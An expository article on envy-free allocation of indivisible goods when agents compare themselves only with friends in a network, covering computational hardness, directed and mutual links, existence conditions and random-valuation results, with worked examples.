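# Envy-free allocation of indivisible goods in friendship networks

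## Envy and goods that cannot be split

Fair division is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies how to share things among people who value them differently. Heirs dividing an estate, divorcing couples, flatmates choosing rooms and universities with too few places in popular courses all face this problem. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus first modeled it formally in 1948, using a cake that could be cut anywhere. Much of the later work concerns indivisible goods, such as a bicycle, a painting or a seat in a seminar, which must go whole to one person or to nobody. Since about 2017, researchers have also added networks of friends or acquaintances to the model, so that people compare their share only with the shares of those they know.

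### Agents, goods and values

The *agents* are the parties who receive items. They are usually people but may be towns or departments. A *good* is an item that cannot be split between agents and that nobody dislikes. The second condition excludes chores, as well as items that people like or dislike depending on what else they own. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Hsu, 2025) gives the example of dog food, which is useful to someone who has a dog but clutter to someone who has only a cat. An agent's *bundle* is the set of goods it receives, which may be empty. An *allocation* assigns goods to agents so that no good goes to more than one agent.

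A *valuation* is the number an agent attaches to each bundle, with 0 for the empty one. Ten goods make 1,024 possible bundles, which is a lot of numbers to ask anybody for, so most work assumes some structure:

- A valuation is *monotone* if extra goods never lower it. A left boot may still be worth nothing without the right one.
- It is *additive* if a bundle is worth the sum of its goods. Ten numbers then describe an agent's taste for ten goods, at the price of ruling out the boots.
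- Valuations are *identical* if all agents value every bundle alike.
- *Binary* valuations are additive, with each good worth 0 or 1 to each agent, so that each agent in effect ticks the goods it likes.

*Envy-Free Allocations Respecting Social Networks* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2020) defends the last two, which look crude, on practical grounds. People find it tedious to score items and make mistakes when they try, whereas ticking items is easy. An organiser who cannot survey everyone may also have to use the average answers from a sample for the whole group.

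Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, work through an example with three agents, four goods and additive valuations. With names put to the agents and the goods, the values are:

| | Bicycle | Lamp | Radio | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Ben | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cleo | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose Ana gets the lamp and the radio, Ben the desk and Cleo the bicycle. Ana values her bundle at 6 + 6 = 12, the desk at 8 and the bicycle at 10. Ben values his desk at 10, the bicycle at 10, and the lamp and radio together at 5 + 5 = 10. Cleo also values all three bundles at 10. Nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, so the allocation is envy-free despite the ties.

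If Ana instead gets the bicycle, Ben the lamp and the radio, and Cleo the desk, Ana envies Ben, because she values the bicycle at 10 and his bundle at 12. Ben and Cleo still envy nobody.

Let v_i be the valuation of agent i and A_i its bundle. Agent i *envies* agent j when v_i(A_j) > v_i(A_i), and an allocation is *envy-free* (EF) when v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every pair of agents. Both sides of the inequality use the same agent's numbers, so Ana's 10 need not mean the same as Ben's 10, and doubling every number in her row would not change whom she envies.

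The idea of envy-free division comes from *Puzzle-Math*, a 1958 book of puzzles by the physicist George Gamow and Marvin Stern. In one puzzle, three people share some brandy, and each has an opinion about which glass holds the most. Duncan Foley brought the idea into economics in 1967.

### One good and two agents

When a resource can be divided freely, an envy-free division exists for any number of people. With two people, one can cut and the other choose. In 2016, Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a procedure that always reaches an envy-free division in a finite number of steps, however many people there are.

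When goods are indivisible, an envy-free allocation is not guaranteed to exist, even with two agents and one good. If Ana and Ben both want a single bicycle, whoever doesn't get it has an empty bundle worth 0 and envies the other, so neither way of allocating the bicycle is envy-free. The same happens whenever there are fewer goods than agents and everyone wants every good, because someone gets nothing.

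Scarcity causes envy only when several agents want the same good. If there is one bicycle and Ben has no use for it, Ana can have it and neither envies the other.

Tossing a coin for the bicycle is fair beforehand because Ana and Ben have equal chances, but the loser still envies the winner afterwards. Other researchers have weakened envy-freeness, for instance by allowing envy that would disappear if one good were removed from the envied bundle, or have restricted who compares with whom.

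### Handing everything out, and wasting nothing

Ana and Ben will also not envy each other if neither gets the bicycle, because each then has 0 and sees the other with 0. Bredereck and colleagues note that an allocation that gives nothing to anybody is always envy-free, whatever the agents like and whomever they look at. Asking whether an envy-free allocation exists is therefore pointless unless a further condition rules this one out.

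The simplest such condition is that the allocation be *complete*, meaning that every good goes to someone. The impossibility with one bicycle applies only to complete allocations.

A more demanding condition concerns waste. One allocation *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. An allocation that no other dominates is *non-dominated*; economists also say Pareto-efficient. Here are the two allocations from above, and a third:

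| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Value to each | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | bicycle | lamp, radio | desk | 10, 10, 10 | Ana envies Ben |
| Second | lamp, radio | desk | bicycle | 12, 10, 10 | none |
| Third | bicycle, lamp | desk | radio | 16, 10, 10 | Ben envies Ana |

The second allocation dominates the first, since Ana gains 2 and nobody loses. The third dominates the second in the same way, and no allocation dominates the third. But Ben, whose own goods are worth 10 to him, now sees a bicycle and a lamp that he values at 15.

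A complete, envy-free allocation can be wasteful, and in this example every such allocation is. An agent who envies nobody must value its own bundle at no less than a third of the total, which is 10 for each of the three, so neither Ben nor Cleo can hold only the lamp. If Ana held only one good, it would have to be the bicycle. One of the others would then hold the lamp plus the radio or the desk, worth 12 or 14 to her, and she would envy that person. Ana must therefore hold the lamp and one other good. If the other good were the bicycle or the desk, Ben would envy her, because he would value her bundle at 15 and his own single good at no more than 10. That leaves Ana with the lamp and the radio, worth 12 to her, and the third allocation dominates any such arrangement.

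If fairness is not required, a non-dominated allocation always exists, because there are only finitely many allocations and a sequence in which each one dominates the last must end. A complete envy-free allocation may not exist, and finding out whether one does can take a lot of work.

### Two equal sums

Checking whether a proposed allocation is envy-free is quick. Each agent compares its own bundle with each of the others, which makes 90 comparisons for ten agents. Finding an envy-free allocation can be harder. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the contrast with a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check.

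Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, have identical additive valuations. Ana does not envy Ben if her bundle is worth at least as much as his, and the same holds for Ben, so both are free of envy only when the two bundles are worth the same. An envy-free allocation that assigns every good therefore exists exactly when the goods can be divided into two sets of equal total value. Deciding whether this is possible is the Partition problem.

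Goods worth 9, 7, 6 and 4 can be split into two bundles of equal value, because 9 + 4 = 7 + 6 = 13. Goods worth 9, 7, 5 and 5 have the same total, but the closest split is 14 against 12. Four goods have only eight possible splits, which are easy to check. Thirty goods have more than 500 million, and each additional good doubles the count.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is *NP-hard* if a computer can quickly translate every problem in NP into it, so that a fast method for solving it would solve them all quickly. Partition is NP-hard, and any list of numbers can be read as the values of goods to two agents with identical valuations, so deciding whether a complete envy-free allocation exists is NP-hard too. Amanatidis and colleagues trace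 the argument to a 2004 paper by Richard Lipton and co-authors, and Bu and Tao (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, restate it for two agents with additive valuations.

The label describes the worst case, and many particular problems are easy, such as the one with the bicycle and the desk. The size of the numbers also matters. Sixty goods, each worth a whole number up to 100, total at most 6,000, so a computer can go through them one at a time and keep a list of the sums they can make, which never exceeds 6,001 entries. Bu and Tao use a similar table to show that the search is fast whenever the number of agents and the value of each good both stay below a fixed limit. The two-agent case is hard because the values can be very long numbers.

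Most computer scientists believe that no fast methods exist for NP-hard problems, but no one has published a proof. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open when Basu and Sabin wrote about it on 28 November 2026.

### Networks

So far, every agent has compared itself with every other agent. In a network, each agent is a point with links only to the agents it compares itself with.

Links can be *undirected* or *directed*. An undirected link is mutual, as between friends who see each other's shares. *Minimum Envy Graphical House Allocation Beyond Identical Valuations* (2026), a paper on giving each agent one house, uses undirected links, so two neighbours may each envy the other. A directed link runs one way. Bredereck and colleagues mention the followers of a social-media celebrity, who know far more about the celebrity's life than the celebrity knows about theirs, and subordinates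 who do not compare their rewards with the boss's.

A few undirected networks come up often. In a *path*, the agents form a row and each is linked to the next. A *cycle* is a path whose last agent is also linked to the first. A *star* links one central agent to each of the others, who have no links among themselves. A *triangle* is three agents who are all linked to each other. The *complete* network links every pair, so ten agents have 45 links, compared with 9 in a path or a star.

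The main property of a network with directed links is whether it is *acyclic*, meaning that no chain of links returns to its start. For example, if Ana looks at Ben, Ben looks at Cleo, and there are no other links, the network is acyclic. Hierarchies often have this form. An acyclic network always contains at least one agent at whom nobody looks, because a walk backwards along the links from any agent can never revisit an agent and so must end at one with no incoming links.

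Adding a link from Cleo to Ana makes the network *strongly connected*, meaning that every agent can reach every other by following links. Bredereck and colleagues suggest classmates or teammates as typical cases. A mutual link counts as two directed ones, so a network with even one mutual link is not acyclic, and a connected undirected network is always strongly connected.

Many networks are neither acyclic nor strongly connected. If Ana and Ben look at each other and Ben also looks at Cleo, who looks at nobody, then Ana and Ben form a strongly connected group and Cleo is outside it. A professional association may have a similar structure on a larger scale, with leading members of different local branches watching one another while ordinary members ignore their counterparts in other branches.

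## Comparing only with friends

A friendship network records whom each agent compares itself with. Envy-freeness then requires only that no agent prefers a friend's bundle to its own. Bredereck and colleagues call this *graph envy-freeness*, and other papers call it social or local envy-freeness.

### The definition

An allocation is graph envy-free if v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every link from an agent i to an agent j, rather than for every pair of agents. A mutual link requires two comparisons, one in each direction, so ten agents joined in a path by mutual links need 18 comparisons instead of 90.

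In the *strong* version, every agent must value its own bundle strictly more than each friend's, so v_i(A_i) > v_i(A_j) for every link. The version with ≥ is sometimes called weak, and is what "graph envy-free" means on its own.

Suppose Ana and Ben are friends with identical valuations, and they have two identical pens to share. Giving them one pen each is graph envy-free. No allocation is strongly graph envy-free, because Ana's bundle would have to be worth more than Ben's and Ben's more than Ana's. With identical valuations, strong graph envy-freeness is impossible in every network that contains a cycle. It can be achieved when valuations differ, for instance if Ana wants only a camera and Ben wants only a book.

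The strong version also guarantees that every agent with a friend to compare with gets something it values, because the agent must strictly prefer its own bundle to the friend's and no bundle is worth less than 0. The weak version does not guarantee this.

### A camera and a book

Ana and Cleo each want only the camera, and Ben wants only the book. Ben is friends with both Ana and Cleo, but Ana and Cleo have never met.

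If Ana gets the camera and Ben gets the book, the allocation is complete and graph envy-free. Ana and Ben each have what they want, and neither wants anything their friends have. Cleo gets nothing, but she compares her bundle only with Ben's, and the book is worth nothing to her.

Now suppose Ana and Cleo become friends. If either of them has the camera, the other envies her. If Ben has it, both envy him, so no complete allocation is graph envy-free any more.

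Two goods and three agents allow nine complete allocations, few enough to check by hand for several networks:

| Links | Graph envy-free allocations | Who can hold the goods |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | anyone |
| Ana–Ben | 4 | camera: Ana or Cleo; book: Ben or Cleo |
| Ana–Ben, Ben–Cleo | 2 | camera: Ana or Cleo; book: Ben |
| Ana–Ben, Ben–Cleo, Ana–Cleo | 0 | – |
| Ana–Cleo | 3 | camera: Ben; book: anyone |
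| Ana–Cleo, Cleo–Ben | 0 | – |

The networks in the third and last rows are both paths with two links. They differ only in who is in the middle, but one allows two fair allocations and the other allows none. *Local Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems* (Beynier, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2019) contains a similar example, in which three gardeners work one after another and each sees only the jobs of those on neighbouring shifts. A fair assignment of jobs exists for one order of shifts, but not after two of the gardeners swap places.

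### Adding and removing links

In the first four rows of the table, each new link leaves fewer fair allocations. In general, adding a link never makes an unfair allocation fair.

An allocation that is graph envy-free in a network stays graph envy-free when any links are removed, because every remaining link was there before and its inequality already held. So if an allocation is graph envy-free after links are added, it was also graph envy-free before.

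The proof makes no assumptions about the goods or the valuations, and it also works for the strong version. Abebe, Kleinberg and Parkes (2016) give it in *Fair Division via Social Comparison* for a resource that can be cut anywhere.

Graph envy-freeness is the same as ordinary envy-freeness when the network is complete, and every allocation satisfies it when the network is empty. Any other network on the same agents requires only some of the complete network's comparisons, so an allocation that is envy-free in the ordinary sense is graph envy-free in every network.

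The rule does not cover two networks when neither contains the other, such as the two paths above. It also assumes a fixed set of agents. If Ana and Ben are friends who both want a single bicycle, no complete allocation is graph envy-free. If Cleo joins and neither of them compares themselves with her, giving her the bicycle is graph envy-free.

Not every notion of fairness behaves this way. Abebe and colleagues also study *local proportionality*, which requires each agent to value its own share at no less than the average of its friends' shares. Suppose Ana values her own share at 3 and that of Ben, her only friend, at 4, so her share falls below the average. If she befriends Cleo, whose share she values at 1, the average drops to 2.5 and the new link makes the allocation fair to her. Abebe and colleagues prove that for any two different connected networks on the same agents, there are valuations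 and an allocation that is locally proportional in one network but not in the other.

### Friends sharing a cake

Abebe and colleagues study cake-cutting, the division of resources that can be split freely. An envy-free division always exists in this setting and is also graph envy-free in every network, so the remaining problem is to find one efficiently.

*Networked Fairness in Cake Cutting* (2017) gives a procedure for trees, which are connected networks without cycles. A simple procedure for all networks would be a much bigger achievement. *Cake Cutting on Graphs* (2019) points out that it would also work in the complete network and so solve the ordinary problem, for which no one has found a simple solution in decades. *Thou Shalt Covet The Average Of Thy Neighbors' Cakes* (2021) lists the best general bounds on how many questions a procedure for the ordinary problem must ask n agents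 about their values. The lower bound grows like n², while the upper bound is a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below.

Requiring fairness can also greatly reduce total value in networks with few links. Abebe and colleagues compare the highest total value of any division of the cake with the highest total value of a fair division. In the worst case, the ratio between the two grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of agents in every connected undirected network, however few links it has.

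With goods that cannot be split, cutting links can turn an impossible problem into a possible one, as the camera shows.

### Rewards for a team

One-way links leave more room for envy-free allocations. Bredereck and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to reward a successful team of three: a key account manager, who is the team's chief, and two sales managers. Company policy is to hand out all four available rewards, which are a language course, an appearance in a television documentary, a new office and an employee-of-the-month award. Each person ticks the rewards they would like, and considers the outcome unfair if swapping bundles with a colleague would give them more ticked rewards.

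If three people receive four rewards in total, at least one of them gets two or more. Given the answers in the example, no complete allocation is fair if all three compare themselves with one another.

The company, however, thinks a chief deserves a better reward, and the sales managers do not compare themselves with her. She still compares herself with them, since her reward should be at least as good as theirs. This leaves four of the six comparisons, and a fair solution now exists. The chief gets the office and the award, both of which she ticked, and each sales manager gets one of the other two rewards. Each sales manager then has one reward they like, so neither envies the other.

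If all links had to be mutual, the company would have had to keep both the sales managers' comparison with the chief and the chief's comparison with them, or drop both. The direction of a link also matters in the camera example. If Ana starts comparing herself with Cleo but Cleo does not compare herself with Ana, the camera can still go to Ana but no longer to Cleo.

A mutual link is equivalent to two directed ones, but Beynier and colleagues caution that an algorithm or hardness proof for networks of mutual links may not apply to networks of directed links, or vice versa.

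### Whom people compare themselves with

The psychological case for the model usually begins with Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954). Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that they compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure. He also proposed that people are less inclined to compare themselves with someone the more that person differs from them.

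Festinger's theory of social comparison supports the idea that comparisons are local, but it concerns opinions and abilities rather than envy over goods. It is also loose enough that Arrowood called it a "masterpiece of ambiguity", according to the encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison Processes*. The theory is about comparison with similar people, who are not necessarily friends. Someone may compare themselves more with a stranger who has the same job than with a friend in another trade.

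*How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2022) reports a field experiment with 2,060 employees of a large bank in Southeast Asia. Employees guessed the average salaries of their managers and peers, and a randomly chosen group then received accurate information. When employees raised their estimate of their peers' pay by 10%, they worked 9.4% fewer hours over the following months. When they raised their estimate of their managers' pay by 10%, they worked 1.5% more hours. Believing that their peers earned more also made them less satisfied with their own pay and jobs, but the researchers found no such effect for managers' salaries.

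That is good evidence for leaving out the link from subordinate to boss, at least in a firm like this one. The employees cared what managers earned, and some would have given up days or even weeks of salary to find out. But they seem to have read a high salary as a sign of what they might earn themselves. The effect was stronger for posts a few promotions away and close to zero for posts out of reach. Cullen and Perez-Truglia warn that the extra motivation may be missing in jobs with little prospect of promotion.

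### An agent with no friends

Bredereck and colleagues raise an objection to their own model. An agent that compares itself with nobody can receive nothing and still count as fairly treated, even if many goods would have made it better off.

The problem is not limited to hermits. In the team example, the company could give all four rewards to the chief. This allocation would be complete, and it would be graph envy-free because the sales managers compare themselves only with each other and neither would have a reward. In the table above, when Ana and Cleo are the only friends, the only fair allocations give the camera to Ben, who has no use for it, because Ana and Cleo do not compare themselves with him.

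Bredereck and colleagues reply that an agent with nothing may be comfortable if it trusts the authority that hands out the goods. Agents may also share a purpose and accept a loss for the greater good, or they may be non-human and have no emotions.

These reasons explain why such an agent might not protest, but they don't show that it has been treated fairly. An organiser could exploit this trust. The strong version helps the sales managers, because each must receive something of value, but it does nothing for an agent without links. Graph envy-freeness therefore works best as one condition among several. It rules out one kind of grievance, but guaranteeing each agent a minimum requires a separate condition.

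### Not seeing and not minding

Cleo accepts her empty bundle because no link joins her to Ana. The reason the link is missing affects how we interpret this result, but not the mathematics.

Cleo may not know what Ana received. *Fair Division through Information Withholding* (2019) describes the network models as settings in which agents can observe only their neighbours' bundles. *On Fair Division with Binary Valuations Respecting Social Networks* (2021) gives a related justification, that people are unlikely to envy those they know little or nothing about. Alternatively, Cleo may know what Ana received and not care. *Thou Shalt Covet The Average Of Thy Neighbors' Cakes* starts from this case, in which a stranger's share does not affect an agent's sense of fairness.

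If Cleo has no link to Ana because she doesn't care what Ana gets, telling her that Ana got the camera changes nothing. If the link is missing only because Cleo didn't know, telling her adds it, and a new link can rule out envy-free allocations but never create them.

There is evidence for both. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a random group of University of California employees about a new website that listed the pay of everyone at the university. The message doubled the share of employees who used the site, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department, although they could have looked up anyone. Those who earned more than the median for their unit and occupation were no happier than before. Those who earned less became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, so some of their earlier satisfaction had depended on not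 knowing what their colleagues earned.

An agent may also work out what it cannot see. Beynier and colleagues consider this objection for their three gardeners, who have a tree to chop, a lawn to mow and a hedge to trim. The third gardener wants to chop the tree but gets the hedge, and she sees the second mowing the lawn, so she can conclude that the first has the tree. Cleo can reason the same way, because she knows that there is a camera and that Ben doesn't have it.

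One of two answers from Beynier and colleagues is that agents usually cannot tell who holds an item they don't see, and may not even know which items were available, so they have no particular person to envy. This is convincing in a large group, but not with three people, where only one person could hold the unseen item. Aziz, Bouveret and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge, Fairness, and Social Constraints*, build such reasoning about unseen shares into the definition of fairness.

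A link can also represent envy that the organiser wants to prevent, regardless of what agents know or feel. For example, an employer may care more about envy within teams, whose members work together every day, than about envy between teams. If employees work in pairs and pool what they receive, the employer can link each employee to everyone except their partner.

On this reading, what Cleo finds out or infers makes no difference. The drawback is that fairness now depends on the organiser's choice of network. Removing a link never makes a fair allocation unfair, so an organiser could make an allocation look fair by deleting the links where one person envies another. Each missing link therefore needs its own justification, such as the pooling of rewards within pairs.

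### Other models with graphs and friends

Several neighbouring problems use the same words for something else.

*Fair Division of a Graph* (Bouveret, Cechlárová and colleagues, 2017) links the goods in a network, whereas a friendship network links people. In its example, a computer science department moves to a new building, and each research group wants offices next to one another. The rooms are the points of the network, adjacent rooms are linked, and every group must receive a connected set of rooms. Each group still compares itself with all the others. *Fair Division of Graphs* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

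In another model, the links themselves are the goods. Each good matters only to the two agents it connects, like a strip of land between two farms, and a solution usually gives it to one of them. Agents may compare themselves with everyone, but they can envy only their neighbours, because no one else holds a good they value. Three farmers in a triangle, with three equally good strips between them, can each take one without envy. Three farmers in a row have only two strips between them, so at least one gets none and envies a neighbour who holds a strip they wanted.

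*Balanced and Fair Partitioning of Friends* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which people take the place of the goods. An organiser seats guests at banquet tables of nearly equal size, and in the simplest version a guest values a table by the number of friends sitting there. A guest is envious if taking the place of someone at another table would give them more friends at their table. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo, with Ben again the friend of both, sit at one table for two and one for one. If Ben sits alone, he would rather have Ana's seat next to Cleo. If Ana sits alone, she would rather have Cleo's seat next to Ben, and if Cleo sits alone, she would rather have Ana's. No seating is envy-free, although the same three people could share the camera and the book without envy.

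The term "graph envy-free" has a second meaning in *Distributed Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, where agents trade with their neighbours and the definition also takes account of the payments they have made to each other.

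## When a fair allocation exists and when it cannot

Removing links can make a fair allocation possible, as with the camera, but it often makes no difference. In some networks, an allocation that is complete and graph envy-free exists whatever the agents' preferences. In others, agents with identical tastes can have a fair allocation only if the goods can be divided into bundles of equal value, just as in the complete network.

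### An agent nobody looks at

An acyclic network always has at least one agent at whom nobody looks. Giving every good to that agent is a complete and graph envy-free allocation, because all agents then look only at empty bundles, which are worth 0 to them. Bredereck and colleagues give this argument and note that a computer can find such an agent in time proportional to the size of the input.

Suppose Ana looks at Ben, Ben at Cleo and Cleo at Dan, and they have six identical mugs to share. A division is envy-free if no one has fewer mugs than the person they look at. Nine divisions meet this condition, including Ana taking all six, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 2, 2, 1 and 1.

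An envy-free allocation exists whenever at least one agent has no incoming links, even if the rest of the network contains cycles. Suppose Ben, Cleo and Dan all watch one another, and Ana watches them but nobody watches her. Ana can then take everything without causing envy. The valuations need not be additive, because every bundle in this allocation is either full or empty.

When all links are mutual, one friendless agent guarantees a complete allocation that is graph envy-free, whatever the others' preferences. Nobody compares their bundle with that agent's, so the agent can receive every good without causing envy. Whether such an allocation is desirable is a separate question, which belongs with the discussion of waste.

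A friendless agent can make an envy-free allocation possible even when nobody may take more than one item. *Minimum Envy Graphical House Allocation Beyond Identical Valuations* considers agents who each receive one house and either like or dislike each house. If the number of agents is odd and nobody has more than one friend, at least one agent is friendless, and an envy-free allocation always exists. With four agents in two pairs of friends, one may not exist. Suppose the first pair likes houses 2 and 4, the second pair likes houses 3 and 4, and nobody likes house 1. Whichever pair gets house 4 must also get the other house it likes, or one friend will envy the other. The remaining pair is then left with house 1 and one house that both of them like, so the friend who gets house 1 envies the other.

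### One connected group with one taste

Now let Dan look back at Ana, so that the row becomes a ring, and suppose that all four value every bundle alike. Let v be their common valuation. If nobody envies the person they look at, then

v(Ana's bundle) ≥ v(Ben's) ≥ v(Cleo's) ≥ v(Dan's) ≥ v(Ana's).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four bundles have the same value. The argument works in every strongly connected network, because links lead from any agent to any other. Bredereck and colleagues state it for additive valuations, but it requires only that the valuations be identical.

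When agents have identical binary valuations and form a strongly connected network, a fair allocation exists if and only if the number of agents divides the number of goods they value. For example, four agents in a ring can fairly divide eight equal goods by taking two each, but they cannot fairly divide six, since each would need one and a half.

Having fewer links does not help in this case. If all bundles are worth the same to everybody, nobody envies anybody, whether or not they are friends. The ring has four one-way links and the complete network has twelve, but the same allocations are fair in both. The same is true of a path, a star or any other connected network of mutual friends. But removing the ring's link from Dan to Ana increases the number of fair ways to divide six mugs from zero to nine.

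Goods of unequal value can sometimes be easier to divide than equal ones. Four agents in a ring can split six goods worth 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, which total 16, into bundles of 4, 4, 3 + 1 and 2 + 2. Six goods worth 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 also total 16 but have no fair split, because the good worth 5 is already more than a quarter of the total. In general, it must be possible to divide the goods into bundles of exactly equal value. Deciding whether this is possible is the Partition problem with more than two bundles, which can take a lot of computation to solve.

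### Several groups

If a network consists of separate groups of friends, agents in the same group must hold equal value, but that value can differ between groups. Suppose a class contains a group of three friends and a group of five, with no links between them, and everyone wants the same kind of book. If each of the three gets a books and each of the five gets b, the number of books must be 3a + 5b.

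Seven books cannot be divided this way. If the five friends get none, the three would have to split seven equally, and if the five get one each, the three would have to split two equally. Eight books work if everyone gets one, nine if the three get three each, and ten if the five get two each. Giving each of the three one more book turns these into solutions for 11, 12 and 13, and repeating this step gives every larger number.

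For two groups of sizes s and t with no common factor, the largest number of equal goods that cannot be divided fairly is st − s − t. For groups of three and five, this is 15 − 3 − 5 = 7. If the sizes have a common factor, infinitely many numbers of goods cannot be divided fairly. For example, groups of four and six can never fairly divide an odd number of equal goods.

A single one-way link between the groups makes this harder. If one of the three looks at one of the five, she must have at least as many books as he does. Because everyone within a group has the same number, each of the three must then have at least as many as each of the five. Such an allocation gives all eight people the same number of books and divides any extra books equally among the three, so the total is a multiple of 8 plus a multiple of 3.

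| Links between the groups | Numbers of equal goods that cannot be divided |
|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| one of the three looks at one of the five | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 10, 13 |
| one of the five looks at one of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17, 19, 22, 27 |
| links in both directions | every number that is not a multiple of 8 |

The direction of the link matters because the group that looks at the other must be served first, and it is harder to give equal shares to five people than to three. With links in both directions, the eight agents form one strongly connected network and the earlier rule applies. With many groups and many one-way links, working out which totals are possible becomes a hard problem.

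### Strict preference around a cycle

With identical valuations, strong graph envy-freeness is impossible for two friends, as in the example with two pens, and for the same reason it is impossible around any longer cycle. In the ring of four, Ana's bundle would have to be worth more than Ben's, Ben's more than Cleo's, Cleo's more than Dan's, and Dan's more than Ana's, so Ana's bundle would have to be worth more than itself.

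If valuations are identical, a single cycle anywhere in the network rules out the strong version. A mutual link is itself a cycle, so if all links are mutual, the strong version is possible only when nobody has any friends.

An allocation is strictly envy-free if everyone values their own bundle more than the bundle of anyone they look at. In an acyclic network, such an allocation exists if there are enough goods. For example, if Ana looks at Ben, Ben at Cleo and Cleo at Dan, and the goods are identical, then Cleo needs at least one good, Ben at least two and Ana at least three, so the minimum is six. Any extra goods can go to Ana. Weak envy-freeness, which only requires that nobody values the bundle of someone they look at more than their own, is possible with any number of goods.

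With equal goods, each agent needs at least as many goods as there are links in the longest chain starting from it, and the minimum total is the sum of these numbers. If a chief looks at nine subordinates who look at nobody, one good is enough. If instead the nine look at the chief and she looks at nobody, the subordinates need one good each, nine in total.

### Differing tastes

In a connected network of mutual friends, a fair allocation can still exist if friends want different things. For example, suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan sit in a ring, each friends with the two people next to them, and have to share a telescope and five records. Ana and Cleo want only the telescope, while Ben and Dan want only records.

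Ana can have the telescope, Ben three records and Dan two. Cleo gets nothing, but her friends Ben and Dan hold only records, which she does not want. Dan has fewer records than Ben, but they are not friends, so the allocation is still graph envy-free. By contrast, no such allocation of six equal goods existed in a ring when everyone had the same tastes.

If all four were friends, no fair allocation would exist, because at least one of Ana and Cleo would envy whoever had the telescope. In this example, the ring has a fair allocation but the complete network does not, which cannot happen when everyone in a connected network has identical valuations.

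With additive valuations, an envy-free allocation exists if no two friends want the same good. Each good can go to anyone who wants it, and goods that nobody wants can go to anyone. Every agent's friends then hold only goods that are worth nothing to that agent. The camera example meets this condition when Ben is in the middle, but not when the person in the middle is one of the two who want the camera.

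When two friends want the same good, giving it to someone neither of them sees may prevent envy. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan form a ring, and only Ana and Ben want the telescope. Ana sees Ben and Dan, and Ben sees Ana and Cleo, so no one can hold the telescope without causing envy. If Eve joins the ring between Dan and Ana, Dan can take it, because neither Ana nor Ben sees him.

If every good is worth something to every agent, a fair allocation in a strongly connected network is impossible with fewer goods than agents, just as in the complete network, even when agents value the goods differently. An agent with nothing envies any friend who holds a good, so its friends must also have nothing, and so must everyone else it can reach by following links. Bredereck and colleagues observe this for identical valuations, but the same reasoning holds for different valuations if every agent values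 every good. In a strongly connected network, one agent with nothing would therefore mean that nobody holds anything, and the allocation would not be complete. Every agent must therefore receive at least one good.

### How many goods are enough when tastes are random

Researchers study how often envy-free allocations exist by drawing agents' valuations at random. *The Computational Rise and Fall of Fairness* (Dickerson, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) began this line of work. In the basic model, valuations are additive, each agent's value for each good is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and every agent compares themselves with every other agent. The question is how many goods m are needed for n agents before an envy-free allocation is likely, meaning that the probability that one exists approaches 1 as n and m grow.

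The values must differ between agents, but they need not be fully independent. If all agents shared one list of random values, a fair allocation would need bundles with exactly equal total value. When the values are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that such bundles exist is zero, however many goods there are.

An envy-free allocation is unlikely when there are barely more goods than agents. Dickerson and colleagues show this by looking at each agent's favourite good. If three agents have the same favourite, at most one of them can get it, and each of the other two needs at least two goods to avoid envying whoever does. When 100 agents pick favourites at random from 100 goods, they pick only about 63 different goods. At least 37 or so agents then need a second good, which brings the total needed to about 137. Repeating the calculation with more goods shows that, for a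 large number of agents n, fewer than about 1.3n goods are almost never enough.

When there are many more goods than agents, an envy-free allocation is very likely, and giving each good to the agent who values it most usually produces one. If there are n agents and values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent values the goods it wins at n/(n + 1) on average, which is at least two thirds. It values the goods that others win at no more than one half on average. All agents win about the same number of goods, so with enough goods this difference outweighs luck for every pair of agents. The number needed is proportional to n log n. The proof also covers cases in which each good has a common base value and each agent's opinion varies around it.

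In computer experiments with three to ten agents, no more than about 20 goods were needed for at least 99% of random cases to have an envy-free allocation. As the number of goods increased, the share of cases with such an allocation rose sharply from almost none to almost all.

This rule needs so many goods because with fewer, some agents get nothing. Each good goes to a random agent, so it usually takes many goods before the last agent receives one. With 100 agents, it takes about 519 goods on average before every agent has at least one.

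A different method can work with as few as 2n goods, provided that m is a multiple of n. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2018), in *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?*, look for an allocation that gives every agent the same number of goods, r, all of which the agent considers nearly perfect. In the simple version, "nearly perfect" means a value of at least 1 − 2 log n/n, or about 0.986 for 1,000 agents. The method splits the goods into r batches of n. Within each batch, it can very likely match every agent to a different good that the agent considers nearly perfect. An agent could envy another only if it also considered all of the other's goods nearly perfect, and for r of at least 3 it is very unlikely that even one agent does. With r = 2, two agents may well have the same two favourites, so the full method first rules out combinations that could cause envy.

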